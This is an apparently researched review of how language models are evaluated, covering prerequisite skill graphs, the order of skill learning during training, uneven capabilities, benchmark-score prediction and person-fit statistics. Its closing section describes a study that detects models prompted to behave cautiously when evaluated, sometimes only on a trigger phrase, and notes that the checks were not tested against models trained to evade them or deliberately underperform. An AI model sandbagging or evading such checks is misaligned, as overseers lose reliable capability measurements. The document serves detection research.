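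The choice of problems probably weakened the relationship as well. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in all eight initial attempts despite solving every step. These were hard problems with fairly easy steps, so success on the steps varied little, which left little for success on the whole problem to predict. Still, this study and the one by Cui and colleagues both found that success on an advanced problem was a weak predictor of success on the simpler ones, even though they used different questions, models and definitions of prerequisites.

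### Ways around a prerequisite

Earlier studies had found models that solved harder problems but failed easier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024), GPT-4 had the best consistency score, 92.2%. Its failures had causes such as irrelevant details in the easier problem or a misreading of the question. An evaluator could reduce such failures by wording each problem in several ways.

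*Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that answered a deep conceptual question but failed simpler questions treated as its prerequisites. The deep questions often had verbal answers that a model could have memorised, while the simpler ones required calculation. Llama 3 70B, for example, recalled a complex formula correctly but could not apply it. This suggests that the models did not need some of the supposed prerequisites to answer correctly, even if a person would need them to understand the answer.

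A model may also reach an answer without an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the internal activations of a small Llama 3 model on two-step questions that it answered correctly. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite before the final answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. The method could have missed a name stored in another form, and the model was able to identify the director when asked. But if a model can reach the year without first retrieving the name, another model might know the year without knowing the name.

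Models may also bypass prerequisites when answering questions about images. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026), Li, Kuang and colleagues tested models on more than 13,000 questions about handwriting, graphs, circuits, molecules and other symbols. Models often failed to recognise basic features, such as the type of function shown in a graph, yet sometimes did better on reasoning tasks that seemed to depend on them. The researchers think the models used clues in the text and general rules about functions instead of reading the graph. Since recognition and reasoning were separate tasks, the scores do not show how often a model reasoned correctly about a graph it had misread.

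Training can also favour advanced problems over easier ones. *PhysElite* (2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored over ten points higher on hard physics problems than on medium ones, and attributes this to training on Olympiad problems. The medium problems are not necessarily prerequisites of the hard ones, so these scores do not establish that the models solve problems whose prerequisites they fail. However, an evaluator cannot assume that a model that passes the hard set would also pass the medium one.

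## The order in which models acquire skills during training

The results on finished models give little support to a prerequisite graph borrowed from schools, but an evaluator could try to fit a graph to data from models instead. Testing checkpoints saved during training shows when a model acquired each skill. If every model learned multiplication before linear equations and never lost that skill, any model that could solve linear equations could also multiply. The evaluator could then skip the multiplication items for those models without knowing why models learn in that order.

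The reason models learn one skill before another would still matter for new models. A model may learn to convert letters to upper case before it learns to translate French, although translation does not require that skill. Inferring one skill from the other would work only as long as developers kept training models in a similar way.

### The implicit curriculum

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whether open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in a shared order. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their 53 simple tasks included copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital and doing short calculations. They also used 38 composite tasks, which chained simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires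 adding the ending and changing the case.

A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold, which was 80% in the main analysis. Copying emerged first, then simple string operations, changes of word form, and tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Most composite tasks and multistep arithmetic came late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that two models learn roughly one in five pairs of tasks in opposite orders, compared with one in two if the orders were unrelated.

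Model size seems to affect the order at least as much as training data does. The order for OLMo-2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with the order for Pythia-1.4B, an older model from another developer, but only 0.72 with the order for OLMo-2 13B, from its own family. The orders for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size but were trained on very different proportions of computer code, had a correlation of 0.87. An order fitted to small open models may therefore be a poor guide to frontier models, which are much larger and rarely have public checkpoints.

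### Fixed and relative thresholds

How similar the order is across models depends on how the researcher defines emergence. Liu and colleagues tried both a fixed accuracy threshold and a threshold relative to the model's own best score on the task. The table gives the correlations for 36 pairs of models.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
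| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues think the relative thresholds are misleading. If a weak model's best score on a task is 10%, it reaches half of that at 5%, when it still can't usefully do the task. They think a fixed threshold well above chance marks when the model's internal computation for a task starts to work, and that different models reach this point on tasks in the same order.

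Another explanation is that a fixed threshold partly measures how hard a task is, rather than when a model learns it. Suppose a model's accuracy on two tasks rises steadily from zero over a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training, to 100% on one task and 85% on the other. The model passes 80% on the first task after 800 billion tokens and on the second after about 940 billion. With the relative threshold, 80% of final accuracy, it passes both at 800 billion. If the same tasks are hard for different models, a fixed threshold would therefore make the models appear to learn tasks in the same order, even if they don't.

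Tasks that models never learn can also raise the correlation, because Liu and colleagues put them all in last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 30 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 70 in unrelated orders. The rank correlation would still be about 0.65. Recalculating the correlations using only tasks that both models eventually learned would be a good check.

This dispute matters more for theories of learning than for adaptive testing. A skill profile normally uses a fixed mastery threshold, so a shared order of difficulty would be useful even if models learned all the skills at the same time. But item response theory already assumes a shared order of difficulty, and an evaluator needs more than that order to build a prerequisite graph.

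### Composite tasks and their parts

The composite tasks are more direct evidence about prerequisites. Liu and colleagues report 76 cases for the 38 composite tasks, so some tasks presumably count more than once. The composite emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. The expected order therefore did not hold in 29% of cases.

The true rate could be higher. Checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, and a case counted as a success if a composite and its parts emerged at the same checkpoint. A composite that never emerged could also count as coming after its parts. Most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero accuracy throughout training, so they would have passed this test automatically.

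Not every reversal would cause an error in a finished model's profile. If a model learns a composite skill after 300 billion tokens and its part after 350 billion, it violates the prerequisite only between those two points. A more useful measure for adaptive testing would be how often a checkpoint had mastered a composite skill but not its parts.

Some reversals probably come from the design of the tasks. All three cases in which the composite was learned before both its parts involved finding a first letter. In the example of the simple task, the model must give the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", but in the composites it works with a single word, which may be easier. In one composite, the model must give the first letter of a word spelled backwards, which it can do by giving the last letter of the original word. Even with tasks this simple, a composite may not require its supposed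 parts.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They combined the learning curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those that produced similar activations in the model. The average error was about 11 percentage points when they used both simple and composite tasks, but 24 points when they used only simple ones. The learning curves of simple tasks alone therefore predict much less accurately when a model will be able to combine them. The method also needs activations from prompts that the model answered correctly, so an evaluator must still do at least some testing on the composite task.

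A model may also learn a composite task without using its parts. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to infer a rule of the form *b*^(*a*^*x*) mod 59 from examples. Some models saw examples of *a*^*x* and *b*^*x* in the same prompt before the combined rule, while others saw the simple and combined rules only in separate prompts. Both groups became accurate on the combined rule, but the intermediate values were much easier to read from the first group's activations than from the second's. The second group may have stored the values in a form the method couldn't detect, but the result suggests that the way training presents a task can determine whether a model depends on the task's parts.

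### Frequency or dependence

Two theories from 2023 give different reasons why models might learn skills in the same order. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, in which a model's ability consists of many separate skills, learned in order of how much each reduces its prediction errors. The model learns each skill suddenly, but there are so many that its overall performance improves smoothly. It learns the most often useful skills first, so models trained on similar text should learn skills in the same order even if no skill requires another.

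In *Skill-it!*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that language models, like people, learn skills in a natural order. They drew an arrow from skill A to skill B if training on A reduced the data a model needed to learn B, and used the resulting graph to choose training data. This is dependence in training, which a researcher can test by changing the training data.

Later work has not settled which explanation is better. Liu and colleagues object that the skills in the quantization model are often hard to interpret and that the theory leaves out how skills depend on each other. They found that composite skills usually come after their parts, which fits *Skill-it!* well. But "running" spelled backwards is much rarer in ordinary text than "running", so the quantization model would predict the same order.

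Experiments that vary the order of training data suggest that it is not the main reason models acquire skills in the order they do. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained small Pythia models on text in random order and in orders based on word frequency, the age at which people learn words, and variation in verbs. The models went through the same sequence of phases with every ordering, although these phases are statistical patterns in training, not particular skills. Schoenegger, Blevins and Roth (2025) note that ordering text by what people find difficult has had limited success in pretraining. They got better results than random order by ordering text by its difficulty for the model, which is another reason to doubt that a human curriculum describes how models learn.

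Adding a different kind of training can have a larger effect. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logical derivations before training it on ordinary text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the logic training. Its final average was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model, although the two differed by only about 1% on a standard measure of how well they predict text. The gains also varied by type of task, so two models that predict text almost equally well can have quite different skills.

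### The school curriculum

Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), in *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, compared the order in which models learn mathematical skills with the school curriculum. They generated new problems for 44 skills from kindergarten to eighth grade in the Common Core, the mathematics standards that many American states use. They tested checkpoints of several open models and found that the order of learning "measurably correlates" with the curriculum. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) summarises the pattern as simple arithmetic first and algebra later.

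The training data were in random order, so the order of the data does not explain why models tended to acquire skills in the curriculum's order. The early skills may have been easier to learn or more common in the data. In either case, the correlation does not show that the later skills required the earlier ones, and a measurable correlation can still have many exceptions.

Pythia 12B learned skills only partly in curriculum order. Early in training it did best at adding and subtracting within 5, a kindergarten skill, and then two first-grade skills caught up. About halfway through, it began to become proficient at evaluating powers, a sixth-grade skill. But by the end of training it had reached 30% accuracy on only 7 of the 44 skills, so it never reached that level on most of the skills taught between first and sixth grade. With a mastery threshold of 80%, there would be little order to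 observe in this model.

Finished models can also differ too much for any single order to describe them. Gemma 7B and phi-2 had nearly the same overall accuracy on these problems, 62% and 63%. But Gemma 7B scored 94% on multiplying numbers with several digits and 19% on comparing fractions, while phi-2 scored 22% and 90%. Each model has mastered one of these skills without the other, so a prerequisite graph that covers both models can't have an arrow between the two skills.

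### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Evaluators normally test models that have had further training after pretraining. Some of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, and some is reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and receives rewards for success. Either could change the order in which skills improve.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the order in which models acquire skills using Countdown puzzles, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models first mastered expressions with two equally long halves, such as (A + B) ÷ (C + D). They had more trouble with expressions such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), in which the longer part comes last. When the smallest model's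 answer divided one part of an expression by another, it was right 88% of the time if the parts were equally long, 77% if the longer part came first and 61% if it came last. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the same task produced a different order, so the puzzles alone did not determine the order. A graph fitted to models trained one way could therefore have the wrong arrows for models trained the other way.

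Some of the learning did go from parts to wholes. Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The model learned to use them anyway, starting with the three-number pattern. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning on simpler questions can improve performance on harder ones.

Learning individual skills can prepare a model to combine them, but it is not always enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on single data-structure operations brought little or no improvement on tasks that mixed several operations. Training on the mixed tasks clearly helped. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first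 learned individual functions and then, through reinforcement learning, learned to combine them in ways they had not seen.

The best evidence that one skill depends on another comes from changing the earlier training and observing what the model learns later. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) did this in a controlled setting where models solved problems through small reduction steps. Models that had seen few short chains of these steps in pretraining never reliably developed more advanced strategies during reinforcement learning, even if they had seen more individual steps. This showed that the advanced strategies depended on the chains, which a correlation between learning orders could not have shown. But reinforcement learning also compressed the chains into higher-level strategies, so the finished model might no longer perform well when an evaluator tests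 the small steps separately.

Later training can also damage a skill a model already had. Mishra and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved some mathematical skills and made others worse. Suppose a model scores 85% on a prerequisite and 70% on an advanced skill, and instruction tuning changes these scores to 75% and 82%. If mastery requires 80%, the model has now mastered the advanced skill but not its prerequisite, even though it learned the two in the expected order. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens across many models, which would require testing the same skills before and after each stage of training.

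## How uneven model capabilities are across tasks, languages and wordings

Models are uneven across tasks, languages and wordings, and they fail some items that people find easy. Yet benchmark scores are so strongly correlated that researchers can predict many of them from a few. Both can be true because models that are uneven by human standards can still resemble each other, and an average over many items can be predictable even when single answers are not.

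### Across tasks

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the paper that gave the jagged frontier its name, first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Its experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants had to develop and market a new product, an assignment with 18 parts. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interviews, and the researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

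Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on the product assignment, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

The experiment can't show how common such failures were, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail. It also measured people working with a model, so the result depends on how readily the consultants trusted a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with later models. Current models may well solve this case, so the 2023 experiment doesn't show where the frontier is now.

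Papers that test language models often use outdated ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 such papers using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was 3.5 points in the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests, so the 10.45-point figure may be partly due to estimated dates for the other papers.

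More recent scores also show differences between tasks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026 on SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The correlation between the two scores was 0.72, so coding scores account for about half of the variance in science scores. A science score predicted from a coding score would typically be wrong by about 8 percentage points.

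Mathur and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.76, between the number of ideas models produced on general questions and on scientific ones. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The best ones had different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and was weaker in fundamental physics. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they are more uneven, because a count with no upper limit usually varies more as its average rises.

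Gans gives a theoretical reason why better models may stay uneven. In Gans's example, a bridge has spans of 2 and 8 metres, and longer spans are less safe. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but someone crossing still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Similarly, a better model's errors become smaller everywhere while their relative sizes stay the same. This assumes improvement is spread evenly, but developers who find a weakness can train on it specifically, which could make a model less uneven.

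### Items that people find easy

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and colleagues drew attention to language models that fail items people find easy. On questions about pictures, at least, the strongest current models seldom all fail the same easy item. *HumanVQA* (2026) identifies 518 items that at least 85% of participants answered correctly when they knew the question while looking at the picture. All eleven strong models solved the same 261 of these items, and there were only two that nine or more models failed.

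On each of the other 257 items, therefore, at least one model failed. This could happen even if every model were very good. If each model failed 6% of the items, independently of the others, only about half the items would have correct answers from all eleven. An evaluator could safely predict a high score on such items but could not say which ones a given model would fail. All eleven models were also right on 18 items that at least half of the human participants got wrong.

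The mismatch is larger for physical reasoning about videos. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 between how hard a video was for people and how hard it was for models. On the videos that people found hardest, models scored 19.8 points higher than people. This isn't evidence that the models reasoned better, because the researchers had selected videos that people got wrong, so even a model that guessed could have outscored people. One of the models, V-JEPA2, was near chance on these videos.

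The same study measured the overlap between two test takers' errors by dividing the number of errors they shared by the number that either made. The average was 0.41 for two models and 0.26 for a model and people. The models' errors were more like each other's than like people's, although most of the errors that either member of a typical pair made were not shared.

On other tasks, model performance matches human performance more closely. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67, across 160 items, between human accuracy on an item and the share of models that solved it. Human accuracy was 48.7% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed and 84.6% on items that at least three quarters solved. Averaging over models strengthens this relationship, since the correlation between human accuracy and the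 answers of DeepSeek-R1 alone was 0.53.

The choice of difficulty scale depends on the purpose of the test. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) bases its scale on students' error rates in South Korea's national college entrance exam. Measures based on other models predict a model's accuracy better, so an adaptive test that only has to predict a model's answers should calibrate its items on models. But these measures define difficulty by what models find hard, so they can't be used to study whether models fail where people fail.

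### Languages and wordings

In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of language by having a model play games against itself, with each side given the same rules and board positions in a different language. The study covered six games, eight languages and three small open models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Native speakers checked the translations. For every pair of languages, the side using each language moved first in 400 games, so move order favored neither language.

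For each language, the researchers calculated wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, and averaged the result over opponents in the other languages. This margin runs from −1 to 1 and would be close to 0 in every language if language made no difference. The gap between the best and worst languages, averaged over the three models, was 1.07 in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing resources, but 0.13 in Kuhn Poker, a simplified card game. English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest.

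Some of these failures came from the language the model reasoned in. Gemma 4 had a margin of −0.22 when it played tic-tac-toe in German. Its margin rose to 0.20 when the game stayed in German but the model reasoned in English, close to the 0.25 it achieved entirely in English. In Nim, which has a known winning strategy, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 mentioned that strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. The models seem to have had the skill but could not use it reliably in every language.

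A slight advantage can decide most games between otherwise equal players, so the margins don't measure how much skill a model loses. A model also loses the game if it repeats an invalid move, whatever its strategy. Frontier models may be much more consistent than these small ones. Still, average benchmark scores did not predict consistency. Gemma 4 had the lowest average on a multilingual knowledge test but varied least across languages, while Qwen3 had the highest average and varied most.

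Irrelevant details can also change answers within one language. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on questions from a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models rated the problems in separate conversations, without solving them. Their ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise predicted success poorly. An evaluator should therefore not skip items because the model being tested rates them as easy.

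Models differ in which misleading wordings they fail on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tests 12 models on common-sense questions in which a prominent detail suggests the wrong answer. The five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open models, including two versions of DeepSeek V4. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. The similarity measure is also low when one model fails far fewer items than the other, so differences in overall strength may explain some of this result.

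Even the software that runs a test, called the harness, can affect scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which scores changed by 1 to 3 points when researchers repeated identical prompts, and by more than 5 points when they used a different harness. A difference of this size between a model's scores on two skills may not reflect any difference in its abilities.

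### Predicting many scores from a few

The best recent evidence that models are regular comes from the same paper, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. It uses 2,604 published scores, collected by May 2026, for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. After rescaling the scores, it predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

(average of *m*) + (average of *b*) − (overall average) + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂,

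where *u*₁ and *u*₂ describe the model and *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe the benchmark. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. Simply predicting each benchmark's average gave a median error of about 10 points. On a larger collection from August 2026, the method's error was 4.4 points.

Although the median error was small, the prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. A safety suite was the hardest benchmark to predict from any other single benchmark, and its correlation with its best predictor was only 0.62. The published scores may also make models look more regular than they are, because developers choose which results to publish and may leave out unusually bad ones.

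The researchers also tested the method on 27 models released in 2025, using only earlier models to make the predictions. The median error was 9.2 points after they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 after five and 2.6 after ten. But they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error, so the 2.6 figure understates the error on unseen benchmarks. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores. With ten errors counted as zero, its reported median of 0.5 was roughly the smallest error among the remaining eleven. The zeros affect the median less for models with many scores. After ten revealed scores, the median was 4.2 points for GPT-5, which had 67 scores, and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79.

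Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that account for the correlations between scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* summarises three earlier analyses:

- Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.
- Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks.
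- Burnham (2025), at the research group Epoch AI, found a general factor and a smaller one related to the model's developer.

In the newer data, two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in scores. The larger factor tracks general capability. The other has coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web search by agents at the other. But the researchers could calculate these percentages only for small groups of models with complete scores. One group had six models and 13 benchmarks, and five factors would explain all the variance in any table that size.

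The wide range of model strength also strengthens the general factor. The 84 models run from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5, and a very small model does badly at almost everything. Correlations would probably be weaker among models of similar strength, which are often the ones an evaluator wants to compare.

### Cognitive profiles

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, looked for regularity in abilities instead of benchmark scores. Two language models rated how much each of 19,535 benchmark items demands of various cognitive capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers combined the capabilities into eight dimensions. For each dimension *k* that an item requires, the margin *m*_k is the system's estimated capability minus the item's demand. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where

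*z* = α − log[(1/*K*) Σ e^(−*m*_k)],

*K* is the number of dimensions the item requires and α is a constant. Low margins affect the chance of success most. If α is 0 and the two margins are 3 and −1, the chance is 42%, compared with 73% if the margins were simply averaged.

The six Google and OpenAI systems had similar profiles. Their average estimated levels were 5.6 for semantic memory (knowledge of facts), 4.0 for language, 2.0 for action planning and 0.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level. Its lead was especially large in action planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next system 2.37.

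The method may partly explain the similar profiles. A level of 4 on one of the eight scales need not represent the same ability as a level of 4 on another. If the ratings understate how much object permanence the items require, every system will appear weak at it. Raw accuracy differed much less than the estimated levels, at 59% on items that require semantic memory and 46% on those that require object permanence. The items were also mostly text, and the systems included older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini.

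### The regularity each test requires

Factor analysis can't detect unevenness that all models share, because the analyst first subtracts each benchmark's average. Suppose every model scored about 90% on contract law and 20% on reading clocks. The models would be very uneven by human standards, but the subtraction would remove the difference between the two scores. A new model's scores would be easy to predict despite the unevenness.

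Averaging also hides differences between items. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of solving any given item on a 400-item benchmark, and their errors are independent. Their total scores would typically differ by only two or three points, but exactly one model would be right on about 32% of the items. The Phi-3 and DeepSeek models in Luo and colleagues' study disagreed slightly more often than that.

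Each method of testing therefore relies on a different regularity:

| Method | What has to be regular |
|---|---|
| Predicting benchmark scores from other benchmarks | Average scores across models |
| Adaptive testing on one ability scale | The order of item difficulty across models |
| Cognitive diagnosis | Success on items that require the same skills |
| Knowledge space theory | Each prerequisite, in every model tested |
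| Scoring a random sample of items | Nothing beyond the sample representing the full set |

Only methods that take their item difficulties or prerequisites from people also need models to resemble people. An adaptive test calibrated on models can work even if the order of difficulty differs from what a teacher would expect. But it needs roughly the same items to be hard for different models, and the scattered failures in *HumanVQA* suggest that this assumption is unreliable for items that nearly every model solves.

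A strong correlation between two benchmarks is not enough to justify treating one skill as a prerequisite for the other. If scores on two skills follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.72, as in Amin's data, about 24% of the models in the top half on one skill will be in the bottom half on the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is still 14%. At that correlation, an evaluator who set the mastery threshold at the median and assumed that models with the advanced skill also had the prerequisite would be wrong about one in seven of them.

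## How a broken prerequisite produces a false profile

A model that violates a prerequisite can answer every question in line with its real skills and still receive a false profile. Suppose two such models take the three-question test on the five mathematical skills and never slip or guess. One lacks only linear equations (*d*), and the other lacks only addition (*a*).

| Actual skills | Answers | Reported skills | Error |
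|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, e | *d* wrong, *b* right, *c* right | a, b, c | False absence of *e* |
| b, c, d, e | *d* right, *c* right, *e* right | a, b, c, d, e | False mastery of *a* |

The test skips quadratic equations (*e*) after a wrong answer on linear equations, and skips addition after a right one. Both profiles are consistent with every answer given. Each of the eight possible sets of answers leaves two skills untested, so it fits four of the 32 combinations of skills, three of which violate the prerequisite graph. A model with any of the 24 forbidden combinations therefore gets a false profile that none of its answers contradict.

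Allowing for slips and lucky guesses makes the test longer but does not expose the error. With both rates at 0.1, the half-split rule selects questions on *d*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *c* for the model that can't solve linear equations. The state {a, b, c} then has a probability of 96%, and the estimated chance that the model can solve quadratic equations is about 1%. The model that can't add gets five questions on *c*, *d* and *e* and answers them all correctly. The full domain then has a probability of 97%, and the estimated chance that the model can't add is about 1 in 60,000.

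### How noise parameters hide a violation

A violation can stay hidden even when the evaluator tests both skills. Suppose the test covers only linear equations (*d*) and quadratic equations (*e*), the slip and guess rates are 0.1, and the model always fails *d* and always passes *e*. The evaluator starts by treating the three permitted states as equally likely, then asks one question on each skill per round.

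| State | Probability of the answers in one round | Probability of the state after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 50% |
| *d* only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Under 0.001% |
| Both skills | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% |
| *e* only (forbidden) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0% |

Under "neither", every right answer must be a lucky guess, and under "both", every wrong answer must be a slip. These are equally improbable, so the probability stays evenly split between the two states however often the evaluator repeats the questions. After five rounds, the forbidden state fits the answers 9⁵ = 59,049 times better than either of them, but its prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it. The evaluator sees a 50% chance of mastery for each skill, which looks like a reason to ask more questions.

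The even split depends on the two error rates being equal. With the rates in ALEKS, about 20% for slips and 2% for guesses, the same ten answers favour "both" over "neither" by about 36,000 to 1, so the profile wrongly includes linear equations with high confidence. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 25%, as for four-option questions, they favour "neither" by 39 to 1, so the profile wrongly omits quadratic equations with fairly high confidence. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the assumed error rates alone determine which false profile it gets.

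Estimating the error rates from data can hide a broken prerequisite. Suppose that 50 of 100 models have both skills, 30 have neither and 20 have only quadratic equations, and that none of them slips or guesses. If the test has one item per skill, the analyst can fit these results perfectly by putting 70 models in the state "both" and giving the linear-equation item a slip rate of 29%. The high slip rate is the only sign of trouble. With five linear-equation items, this explanation no longer fits, because 20 models fail all five and independent slips at that rate would produce hardly any such failures.

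### Checks for misfit

An evaluator can first count the answers that would have to be slips or guesses if the best-fitting state were correct. In the five-round example, there are five out of ten. If the model were in a permitted state with an error rate of 10%, five or more errors would occur at most 0.16% of the time.

Evaluators can locate a broken prerequisite by counting reversed pairs, in which a model gets the prerequisite item wrong and the item that depends on it right. With slip and guess rates of 10%, a model in any permitted state reverses a given pair at most 9% of the time, so noise is unlikely to explain 25 models out of 100 reversing the same pair. For multiple-choice items with a guess rate of 25%, the limit rises to about 19%.

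The evaluator can also compare the structure with an unrestricted model that permits every combination. In the two-skill example, the unrestricted model adds "*e* only" as a fourth state, with all four equally likely beforehand. The answers favour the unrestricted model by about 4 to 1 after one round, 31 to 1 after two and 22,000 to 1 after five. Thirty skills have about a billion combinations, so in a larger domain it may be more practical to remove one arrow at a time and check how much the fit improves. Ma and Xu's test makes a similar comparison for a whole population of models.

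None of these checks would have caught the two false profiles from the three-question test, because in each case the evaluator had no answer to a question on the skill that the profile got wrong.

### Person-fit statistics

Psychologists use person-fit statistics to find test takers whose pattern of answers is improbable for their ability, which can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. One of the most popular is *l*_z. If *x*_j is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *P*_j is the predicted chance of a right answer, then

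*l* = Σ [*x*_j log *P*_j + (1 − *x*_j) log(1 − *P*_j)]

*l*_z = (*l* − expected value of *l*) / (standard deviation of *l*).

A strongly negative *l*_z means the pattern is unlikely. Suppose a test has five easy items, each with a predicted success rate of 90%, and five hard ones, each with 10%. A model that solves only the easy items has an *l*_z of 1.1. If it fails two easy items and solves two hard ones, its score is still five out of ten, but its *l*_z falls to −3.2.

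*Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) points out that *l*_z does not follow the standard normal distribution when the analyst estimates ability from the test, although several users have assumed that it does. A conventional cut-off such as −1.96 may therefore flag too many or too few models. It is safer to compare a model's *l*_z with the values that ordinary models produce.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar statistic for 71 language models on 11 medical topics. Unlikely patterns were most common among weak models but occurred at every level of ability. The paper also groups the questions by difficulty. OpenAI's codex-mini, which ranked third overall, got 88.5% of the easiest group right and 98.1% of the next easiest. But several of the other reversals listed are under four percentage points, and one is 0.0, so some may be due to chance.

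The best evidence that person-fit can expose unusual behaviour in language models comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for their weakest category, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. With the cut-off set to flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged 90% of runs in which the instruction covered one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which it covered every request.

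A model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability, so its pattern of responses is not improbable. To catch this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. This comparison and the check for improbable patterns together detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The models were following a prompt and refusing harmful requests, not hiding a skill. The study does not establish that the checks would work on a model trained to evade them or one that deliberately fails capability tests.

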